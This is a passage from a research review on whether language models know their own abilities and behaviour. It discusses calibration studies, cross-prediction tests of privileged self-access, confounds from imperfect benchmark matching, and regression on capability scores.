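Servajean and Servajean's results include two close matches in task performance, though the study was not designed to match models. GPT-5 did almost exactly as well as DeepSeek on the sentiment task and as Mistral on telling speech from writing, and it had the higher AUROC both times. So models can do a task equally well and differ in how well they judge their own answers. The reason for the difference is unclear, because each match covers only one task and GPT-5 is probably the most capable of the three overall. Servajean and Servajean also warn that if metacognitive efficiency varies from task to task, conclusions from one task will not carry over to others.

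Two models can also appear to have similar ability because of a measurement error. Mistral-7B-Instruct and the Llama-3 base model had almost the same accuracy in the second version of Cacioli's study, but the match disappeared when he corrected the grading program.

### Studies that find no gain from reasoning

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success before or during a task, whereas Yoon and colleagues asked after the answer. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers scored each model's capability by averaging its results on four benchmarks, and checked whether self-prediction improved from the weakest to the strongest model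 in each family.

All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would not. This ability, measured by AUROC, rose with capability only in the Claude family. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so part of the rise may be Claude models catching up.

This experiment cannot test reasoning, because the researchers had to switch it off. Otherwise, a reasoning model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report a "prediction" that it had already checked. The same limitation applies to their second experiment, in which models accepted or declined a series of nine paid coding jobs, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model would succeed at about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn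 down about half the jobs and made money, while GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. However, Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, which means it became more cautious but no better at telling which jobs it could do.

The third experiment did test reasoning models. Ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately, worked on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. Four of the ten were reasoning models: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Barkan and colleagues expected these to do better because they thought reasoning training would encourage models to calibrate their confidence and correct course. But the reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC.

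This comparison is weak evidence that reasoning training does harm, because it includes only four reasoning models and does not match models exactly. It is better evidence against a large benefit, since any gain from general capability should have helped the reasoning models too.

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more negative conclusion from five experiments on 17 models in five series. As Liu and colleagues summarise the study, long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging which of their answers were right. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones also lowered their metacognitive sensitivity, and in some series the smallest reasoning model was the best at judging its own answers. Sha and colleagues suggest that larger models write more intermediate steps,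 which help them solve the problem but make it harder to assess the result.

All of their tasks involved manipulating digits. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite on AIME problems, where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned from the reasoning of a larger model, had a much higher AUROC than the ordinary chat model. One possible reason is that a long digit calculation fails through a small slip that leaves no sign of trouble, while a failed attempt at a competition problem often involves dead ends and conflicting results. If so, a model can learn more about its chances from long reasoning on some tasks than on others.

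Liu and colleagues also cite Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), who found no correlation between models' reasoning ability and their awareness of difficulty, even on simple reading exercises. This is limited evidence about self-knowledge, because difficulty is a property of the exercise, and a model could judge it badly while knowing which questions it would get wrong itself. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that larger models matched students' experience of difficulty no better than smaller ones did, but agreed more with each other.

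*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tests self-modeling more directly by asking models about their own outputs, such as how likely they are to refuse a request or which questions they will find hard. Performance did not rise consistently with model size or sophistication. The researchers also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, wrote factual questions that they could clearly get right.

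### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Yoon and colleagues report their largest gains in calibration, which improves whenever an overconfident model becomes more cautious. Sha and colleagues measured sensitivity, where Yoon's gains were mostly small. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other, so the two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

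After working through a problem, a model can draw on how the work went. Beforehand, it has only what it knows about the problem and about itself, so predicting in advance is a harder test and arguably a better test of self-modeling. The final estimates in Barkan's third experiment came after a long series of tool calls, but the model still had to judge code that it could not run against the hidden tests.

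The result also depends on what models are asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 points over confidence alone, though this slightly overstates the gain because the best of seven noisy ratings will usually beat any one of them. Effort was the best predictor on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence were the best predictors on factual recall. A study that measures only confidence could therefore miss self-knowledge that a reasoning model would show if asked about effort.

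Even the scale used to rate confidence affects the results. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models that rated their confidence from 0 to 20 had consistently higher metacognitive efficiency than models that used the usual 0 to 100. They also compare M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from token probabilities with 0.62 to 0.92 from stated confidence. Those figures come from different studies of different models, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is as large as many of the differences that researchers attribute to training.

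The effect of model size is unclear. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' advantage in calibration grew with size, while Sha and colleagues found that the smallest model in a family sometimes had the best sensitivity. Size affects both how much a model knows and how much it writes, and writing less may help on a digit task.

Other researchers avoid self-reports entirely. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* uses a game, a method borrowed from research on animals, to test whether models can make good use of their own confidence. It finds evidence that frontier models released since early 2024 can do this, with stronger evidence for newer models. Newer models are also more capable, so general capability could explain the trend equally well. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report that repeats and extends earlier tests, found that the ability varied with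 the type of question (factual or reasoning) and the format (multiple-choice or short-answer). Some of that variation came from how readily each model acted on its confidence. The ranking of two equally capable models could therefore reverse between a factual quiz and a reasoning test.

### Claude models with different late training

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether nine production Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, could detect concepts that he had injected into their activations. He also tested "helpful-only" variants, which start from the same pre-trained models as the production versions but have late training that teaches them to avoid refusals.

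Lindsey injected concepts into models to test whether they would notice and name them. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall, succeeding about 20% of the time when he injected the concept at the right layer and strength. He suggests that introspection benefits from general improvements in intelligence. But Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable and the most recent models in the test, and they are so closely related that they count for little more than one observation. So we can't tell whether their lead came from capability, newer training data or a change in late training.

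The capability trend did not hold on every test. All the models could distinguish an injected concept from the text in front of them at rates well above chance, though Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. When Lindsey asked models to think about an unrelated word while copying out a sentence, the basic result was the same for every model.

Helpful-only versions give a cleaner comparison because they start from the same pre-trained models as their production counterparts, so any difference must come from late training. Some of the older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better. The most likely reason is elicitation, with refusal training suppressing the production models' reports. A ranking of production models by introspective ability therefore partly reflects how willing they are to answer, and matching two of them on a capability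 score would not remove that difference.

### Equal scores do not mean equal ability

Even when willingness is the same, matching models on a benchmark score leaves some difference in ability, because benchmarks measure general capability with error. Suppose that true ability averages 0 among ordinary models and 1 among reasoning models, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Suppose also that the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, which means that 80% of the variation in scores within a group reflects true ability and the rest is error.

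Now take one model from each group, both with a score of 0.5. The ordinary model has scored above its group's average, and some of that is probably luck. The reasoning model has scored below its group's average, and some of that is probably bad luck. The best estimate of true ability is the group average plus 0.8 times the distance of the score from that average:

- ordinary model: 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.4
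- reasoning model: 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.6

The scores are identical, but the reasoning model is on average 0.2 more capable. This gap is the same whatever score the researcher matches on, and equals (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group averages. If self-knowledge depended only on true ability, a fifth of the original gap in self-knowledge would remain after matching and look like an effect of targeted training.

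A larger study makes the false gap more convincing. Suppose self-knowledge follows true ability exactly. With 10 models in each group, all matched at the same score, the false gap is about one standard error, and few people would take it seriously. With 40 in each group, the same gap is about two standard errors and starts to look like a discovery. Westfall and Yarkoni made the general point for psychology in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016), showing that a larger sample makes false findings more likely when a study controls for something it measures imperfectly.

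A better capability score helps. If four benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.8 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of about 0.94, and the remaining gap falls from 0.2 to 0.06. But benchmarks often share errors. Barkan's capability score averages four benchmarks, but two of them, MBPP and BigCodeBench, are sets of Python tasks, so a model unusually good at Python for its general ability will score too high on both. BigCodeBench also supplied the tasks whose outcomes the models had to predict. The score on MMLU-Pro, another of the four, comes from only 400 questions, which alone gives it a sampling error of about 2 percentage points.

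Published reliabilities can also be too high for this purpose, because a benchmark seems more reliable when the models it ranks are very different from each other. In the example, reliability is 0.83 across both groups together but 0.8 within each group, which is the figure that matters for matching.

A researcher who knows the score's reliability and the group averages can match models by estimated true ability instead of by score. To compare models with an expected ability of 0.5, they would choose ordinary models that scored 0.625 and reasoning models that scored 0.375. The two groups would then have equal true ability on average, even though the reasoning models scored lower.

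The error can also work in the other direction. Reasoning training uses problems that resemble many benchmarks, so it may raise a model's score by more than it raises its general capability. Suppose this adds 0.25 to the reasoning models' scores. Their average score is then 1.25, and a reasoning model that scores 0.5 has an expected ability of 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1.25) = 0.4, the same as the ordinary model. If the increase were larger, the reasoning model would be less capable than its match. A small positive gap between matched models is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher knows something about both kinds of error. The first kind favours reasoning models, so it can't explain a finding of no gain, like Barkan's, but the second kind could.

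### Uneven skills

Two models can have the same average score but be good at different things. Suppose model A gets 80% of mathematics questions and 40% of factual questions right, and model B gets 60% of each right. On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of question, both models score 60%.

Suppose also that neither model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject, so each gives its average accuracy in that subject as its confidence. Model B's confidence is always 60%, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model A's is 80% on mathematics and 40% on facts. Two thirds of Model A's right answers are in mathematics and three quarters of its wrong answers are factual, so a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one half the time (2/3 × 3/4). The two tie another 42% of the time. Counting ties as half, Model A's AUROC is 0.71.

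Model A has some information about itself, namely that it is better at mathematics, but anyone could learn that from its benchmark results. It can't identify which of its mathematics answers are wrong, which is what most researchers want to know when they measure confidence.

The mix of subjects in a test matters when comparing reasoning models because reasoning training tends to make skills more uneven across subjects. In Zeng's comparison, accuracy rose steeply on AIME problems and not at all on factual questions. A test that mixed the two would probably have shown a large gain in AUROC even if the models had learned nothing new about individual answers. Researchers can avoid this by calculating AUROC separately for each subject and matching models within a subject. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failure is easier to predict in some domains than in others, whichever rating they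 used, so changing the mix of subjects can change a score even when the models stay the same.

### Unequal thinking time

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before giving a confidence estimate, while its non-reasoning counterpart writes a few paragraphs. Comparing them therefore measures the effects of both extra thinking and training.

Yoon and colleagues changed how R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.782 with its reasoning intact. When they prevented it from reasoning, AUROC fell to 0.689, below the 0.769 of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which did reason briefly. Using GPT-4.1 to cut the alternatives and backtracking from its reasoning lowered AUROC to 0.734, while cutting only the part where the model thought about its own confidence lowered it to 0.763. The gain seems to come mostly from thinking about the question, which a model can do without any representation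 of itself.

Prompting can also produce much of the gain without reasoning training. When the researchers put three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%. GLM-Z1, which had reasoning training, scored 0.777 in the main test, although the prompts were not identical.

More thinking doesn't always help. Adding the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue did not reliably improve their calibration. Barkan's third experiment tested GPT-5.1 with reasoning off and at medium effort, two settings that use the same weights. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 predicted its success significantly better after finishing a task than at the first step, but at medium effort there was no significant improvement.

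The effect may depend on whether thinking brings in new evidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, all of which the model has to find. Models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence as the questions got harder, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident and missed more answers. Longer thinking on such questions can turn up answers the model had missed, which is a good reason to be less confident.

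A model can't work out a date it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began with a guess of "maybe in 2005" and reasoned until it was fairly sure of its answer, which was wrong. On a question set called FRAMES, wrong final answers first appeared 68.2% of the way through the reasoning, but only 26.3% of the way through at high effort. Some of that drop occurs because the same point is a smaller share of the way through a longer text. But it also suggests that the extra reasoning often went into defending an answer the model had already chosen.

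Researchers could give both models the same number of tokens, or switch reasoning off in both, but either choice puts at least one model in a condition its training did not prepare it for. The best they can do is report results with reasoning off, with an equal token limit, and with each model's normal settings. Models will still use different amounts of reasoning under an equal limit. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that Anthropic's models often wrote shorter reasoning when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote longer reasoning. No model consistently reasoned longer on the questions it was unsure about.

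## Does a model know more about itself than another model could?

Two models with the same benchmark score may not be equally capable. Researchers can avoid part of that problem by giving the second model evidence about how the first behaves, then asking both to predict what the first will do. If the second model is at least as capable and predicts just as well, general competence is enough to explain the first model's score.

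If a model predicts itself better than a second model does, it may have privileged access, which is knowledge of itself that an equally informed outside model could not match. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to infer it from what you do.

### The cross-prediction experiment

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the experiment that most later work responds to. It has four steps:

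1. Give model A a large set of prompts, such as the start of a sentence from Wikipedia, and record its answers.
2. Fine-tune A to answer questions about its own hypothetical answers, such as what the second character would be. A has to reply at once, without written reasoning.
3. Fine-tune model B on the same number and mix of questions about A, with A's behaviour as the correct answer.
4. Test both models on A's behaviour, using kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

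The questions ask for a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the question and just respond to the prompt. Other properties included whether a number would be even and whether a choice would be the more wealth-seeking one. Training used 30,000 examples.

| Predictor | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 31.8% |
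| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% | 48.5% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but Llama still predicted itself better than GPT-4o did. Because each model predicted both itself and the other, we can estimate the size of this advantage. Suppose each score is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the target's predictability, and a bonus when predictor and target are the same model. Adding the two self-prediction scores and subtracting the two cross-prediction scores cancels skill and predictability, leaving the two bonuses. The average bonus is (49.4 + 48.5 − 36.6 − 31.8)/2, or about 15 percentage points.

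A shortage of training data for the outsider doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Memorised facts are not a good explanation either. Binder and colleagues changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further on questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

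Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. If asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would first produce "Fuji" internally and then report the "u".

Self-simulation would also explain where the method fails. When a question concerned a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, the trained models could not beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. The models probably cannot simulate that much text within a single reply. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. The advantage disappeared when models predicted whether a hint or a challenge from the user would sway their answers. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The evidence for privileged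 access therefore comes mainly from short answers, which anyone with access to the model could check by running it.

### Similarity as a rival explanation

When a model lacks evidence about how another model will behave, it may guess that the other would do what it would do itself. If so, its guesses will be right more often about models that resemble it, and no other model resembles it as much as it resembles itself. Binder and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of models that behaved differently, which puts a model guessing this way at a disadvantage when it predicts the other.

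Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. For pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct preference was the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The reported preference came from the model's answers to questions such as which sentence is better English.

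The researchers then correlated one model's reported preferences with another model's direct preferences. If a model has privileged access, its reports should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's, but they did not. On grammar, a model's reports matched its own probabilities significantly better than another model's only when the two models were unrelated, and the difference in correlation was just 0.03. After controlling for how similar two models' probabilities were, the researchers found that a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity predicted. A second experiment on predicting the next word, which included random word sequences with no right answer, gave the same result.

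These results do not refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning. The two groups largely agree about models that haven't been fine-tuned. In Binder's experiment, such models predicted themselves about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The groups disagree about why self-prediction training helps a model more than cross-prediction training helps an outsider. Song and colleagues' correlations were small, never above 0.25 on grammar even within one model, so their test might miss a weak form of access.

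Lindsey accepts both sets of results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He concludes that models model themselves better than they model others because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this does not show they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

### Learning to explain oneself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, moved the test from outputs to internal features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as city names. They inserted features of Llama-3.1-8B into several models and trained each model to describe them.

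The first score in the table measures how well the descriptions agree with reference descriptions, as judged by another language model. The second measures how well the descriptions predict where whole activation patterns will be strong. The training did not include whole activation patterns. Both scores have a maximum of 100, and the standard errors are below 1.

| Model trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with reference | Prediction of new activations |
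|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

General capability can't explain this ranking, since the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. The earlier relative did as well as the target, which supports the similarity explanation. Models with differently sized activations were also at a disadvantage because they need an extra layer to translate the features. The 70-billion-parameter model's second score fell from 33.8 to 12.6 when that layer started from random values.

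A model also learned to explain itself from less data than another model needed. When trained on 0.8% of the available features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final agreement score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own. Comparing the models after little training could therefore show a large self-advantage that shrinks with more data, though some of it remained in this case.

Li and colleagues also found an advantage on a task closer to ordinary self-knowledge. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B got the full prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Without this training, Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time.

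In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried a broader version with essentially the same two models and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompt to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether such an edit would change a behaviour. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on 23,944 about the other. On more than 1,300 new cases for each target model, the other model did as well as the target itself.

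Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target and saw only the conversation, also did about as well as the trained models. In this experiment, a capable model with only the transcript could match one trained on its own behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a varied task may need more training data before it appears. Another possible explanation is self-simulation. Qwen3-8B can predict its answer without a hint by answering the question, which takes one letter, but it can't use this shortcut to estimate how often a long explanation will contain a particular mistake. Self-simulation is probably not the whole explanation, because Binder's negative result on hints doesn't fit it neatly.

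### Results that depend on the choice of outsider

In some experiments, the best outside predictor is far simpler than a language model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which researchers sort sentences into two groups by a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. A linear classifier that saw only the embeddings of the input words, before the model had processed them, did as well as the model or better, so success on this test need not mean that the model has access to its internal states. When the labels instead came from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

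They found the same weakness in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief when the prompt contradicts it. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.57 and 0.50 on the two sets of labels, compared with 0.48 and 0.42 for Gemma 3 27B. The comparison may favour the classifier, which was trained on a set drawn from 450 cases, while the model had 30 examples in its prompt. Both tests still need a simple baseline like this.

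Singh and colleagues add that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model uses its hidden states to classify a review's sentiment, for example, but nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, a model can simulate itself by running its usual computation and reading off the result, without representing itself at all. A self-advantage therefore rules out some explanations based on general ability, but it doesn't prove self-modeling.

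Two other 2026 studies report a self-advantage without fine-tuning. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used four tasks. Models had to:

- predict a particular word of their next response;
- predict their choice in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, without doing the reasoning;
- identify which of five similar questions had produced a response;
- guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of themselves.

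On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the researchers compared each model with an average of other models, and just one model that predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself is enough to undermine a claim of privileged access. The other models also had no training on the target's behaviour, so the target's advantage could come from their unfamiliarity with it rather than from privileged access.

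*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations instead of predictions. One model explains its answer, and a model from another family that gave the same answer also writes an explanation. The researchers measure how much each explanation helps a third model predict the first model's behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more in every family tested. Reasoning models may benefit from access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, the only non-reasoning family, also had a significant advantage. Because the outside explainers always came from other families, their explanations could still have helped less because those models were less similar to the model being explained.

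### Measuring the gap before and after training

To apply this test to reasoning training, researchers need the model's accuracy at predicting itself, S, and an outsider's accuracy at predicting it, O, both before and after training. The change in the gap is

(S after − O after) − (S before − O before).

The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| | Before | After: both scores rise | After: only the self score rises |
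|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts itself | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Outsider predicts the model | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Gap | 5 points | 5 points | 15 points |

The two outcomes are identical in self-prediction. In the middle column, the outsider gained as much as the model, so the 10-point rise can be explained without special self-knowledge. In the last column, the gap between them grew by 10 points, so something about the model's relation to itself seems to have changed.

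On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 10-point change would be fairly clear evidence but a 5-point change would not. Using the same questions for every score usually reduces the error.

The choice of outsider can reverse the conclusion. Suppose reasoning training makes a model better at predicting any system, itself included. If researchers use the same weak outsider before and after training, only the self score rises, and a general gain produces the pattern in the last column. The outsider has to be at least as capable as the model at both points. It also needs new evidence of the model's behaviour each time, because training changes that behaviour. A better design trains two models from different developers to reason, and has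 each predict itself and the other before and after. Averaging the scores in the same way as Binder's figures then cancels any gain in general predictive skill.

Both scores can also rise because training has made the model's behaviour more uniform, and so easier for anyone to predict. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer at each point. Binder and colleagues also checked that their result held on prompts selected so that the trained and untrained models' answers were equally varied.

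Training that targets self-modeling can leave the gap between a model's predictions about itself and another model's predictions about it unchanged. Karvonen's fine-tuning was explicitly about the model's own behaviour and greatly improved its self-prediction. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B almost always claimed that removing the user's stated opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it claimed this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. Another model could learn the same things from the same evidence, so the gap stayed at zero.

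If the gap grows during training, training may only have made existing self-knowledge easier to report. Researchers can measure the gap twice at each point in training, first with ordinary prompts and then after giving every predictor the same short fine-tuning. If reasoning training widens the gap with ordinary prompts but not after fine-tuning, it more likely made existing self-knowledge easier to report than added to it.

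The cross-prediction studies so far provide little evidence about reasoning training, partly because, like Barkan's first two experiments, they prevent models from reasoning. Naphade and colleagues do show that when GPT-5.2 predicted, without reasoning, the choices it would make after reasoning, its predictions were more accurate than its immediate answers. But they did not compare these predictions with another model's, and they suspect that the prediction prompt simply makes a model consider the dilemma more broadly.

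In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show why a model's self-descriptions are worth measuring at several checkpoints. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with random hidden preferences, such as how much noise matters in a washing machine, but never trained it to describe those preferences. Between checkpoints 1,000 and 3,000, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while the correlation between its choices and its description of the preferences rose from 0.25 to 0.83.

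Self-report can therefore improve long after the behaviour it describes does, and a researcher who stopped at the first checkpoint would have missed most of the gain. But the experiment has no outside predictor, and an outsider could infer the model's preferences from enough of its choices. Atkinson and colleagues did this with logistic regression to find out what the model had learned.

### Asking the same question about another system

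Facts about a model, such as its developer, its knowledge cut-off or whether it accepts images, allow a simpler comparison. Researchers can ask a model the same questions about itself and about another system of similar age and prominence. If training raises accuracy from 40% to 60% on both sets of questions (these figures are also invented), the model has probably learned more about AI systems in general or become better at answering such questions. If accuracy rises only on questions about itself, training has probably supplied facts about its own identity. Swapping the roles of the two systems helps to check that one set of questions isn't simply easier.

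A model's advantage on questions about itself is weak evidence of privileged access when developers could have put the answers in its training data or in the instructions that accompany every conversation. For this reason, Binder and colleagues don't count a model's knowledge of its own name as introspection. Their arithmetic example is closer to the problem with reasoning training. A model may know that it is bad at three-digit multiplication because training gave it negative feedback on many wrong answers. Another model could reach the same conclusion from the same feedback, so this would not count as introspection either, but it would still be self-knowledge that came from targeted pressure.

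In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own temperature better than that of other models. The models wrote sentences at different temperatures and judged whether the setting was high or low. They nearly always answered high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and did no better than chance at either. The models probably had no usable access to the setting, but the comparison cannot measure a small advantage when all the models are guessing.

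### What makes an outsider fair

It is hard to give a second model the same evidence about a model that the model itself has. Binder's definition of introspection assumes that the second model has all of the first model's training data, but in practice it gets some examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better, the advantage could therefore come from training data that the second model never had.

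An outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing resources could predict its behaviour almost perfectly by running it. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, predicting the second character of a reply is a borderline case, because running the model on the prompt takes about as much computation as asking it for the prediction.

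An outside model that is too different from the model being tested will predict its behaviour badly for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, while one that is too similar may share the abilities the test is meant to detect. For studying reasoning training, one useful outside model is the checkpoint from just before that training, fine-tuned on the later model's behaviour. The two share an architecture and pre-training, so any advantage the later model has in predicting itself must come from what reasoning training changed. But the earlier checkpoint is less capable, so researchers also need a stronger outside model from another developer.

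Well-known models cause a further problem because later models are trained on text about them. The training data of an outsider released a year after GPT-4o may include GPT-4o's benchmark results and many of its published conversations, so the outsider may predict it well from memory. This can hide a real self-advantage. Researchers can reduce the problem by using unreleased checkpoints and newly written prompts. They should also test the outsider before giving it any evidence about the model, since its score at that point measures how well it predicts from prior knowledge or guesswork alone.

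## What remains after regressing self-knowledge on general benchmarks?

A cross-prediction experiment needs an outside model and thousands of training examples for every model it studies. Regression takes fewer resources because it reuses scores that many models already have. Researchers estimate how much self-knowledge a model usually has at a given level of general capability, then check whether reasoning models have more. Any remaining difference may come from reasoning training itself.

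### The method in steps

1. Make a table with one row for each model and one column for each general benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, benchmarks with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.
3. Find the weights, one for each benchmark, that spread the models out as much as possible when you add up their weighted scores. (The squares of the weights must sum to 1.) This weighted sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score, C.
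4. Fit the equation S = a + bC + tR + error, where S is self-knowledge and R is 1 for models that had reasoning training and 0 for the others.

In the equation, a is the expected self-knowledge of an ordinary model of average capability, and b is the gain in self-knowledge for each extra point of capability. The leftover effect, t, is the difference in self-knowledge between reasoning models and ordinary models with the same capability score.

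This invented example uses six models and two benchmarks. Two positively correlated benchmarks always get equal weights of 1/√2, so C is 0.71 times the sum of the two standardised scores.

| Model | R | Mathematics | Science | C | Self-knowledge (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 30% | −2.19 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.55 | 0.678 |
| 3 | 0 | 70% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.744 |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 40% | −0.55 | 0.728 |
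| 5 | 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 1 | 80% | 70% | 2.19 | 0.838 |

The reasoning models have an average AUROC of 0.772, and the ordinary models have 0.678, a gap of 0.094. The regression gives a = 0.70, b = 0.04 and t = 0.05. The reasoning models' capability scores are 1.10 higher on average, which accounts for 0.04 × 1.10 = 0.044 of the gap, and the remaining 0.05 is t. The same difference appears between models 2 and 4, which have equal capability scores but AUROCs 0.05 apart. Real data would not fit the regression this closely.

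A common shortcut is to regress S on C alone and then compare the two groups' residuals. In the example this gives 0.042 instead of 0.05, because the first regression attributes part of the effect of reasoning training to capability. The shortcut multiplies t by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between R and C, so if ρ were 0.8, only 36% of the effect would remain. To avoid this, R and C need to go into the same regression.

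### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the first three steps in *Safetywashing* to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. Safetywashing is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They scored 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text). The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

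The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675 for the chat models. This almost directly determines the share of variance that the first principal component captures. If each of 12 benchmarks has a correlation of r with every other, the share is (1 + 11r)/12, or 70.2% when r is 0.675.

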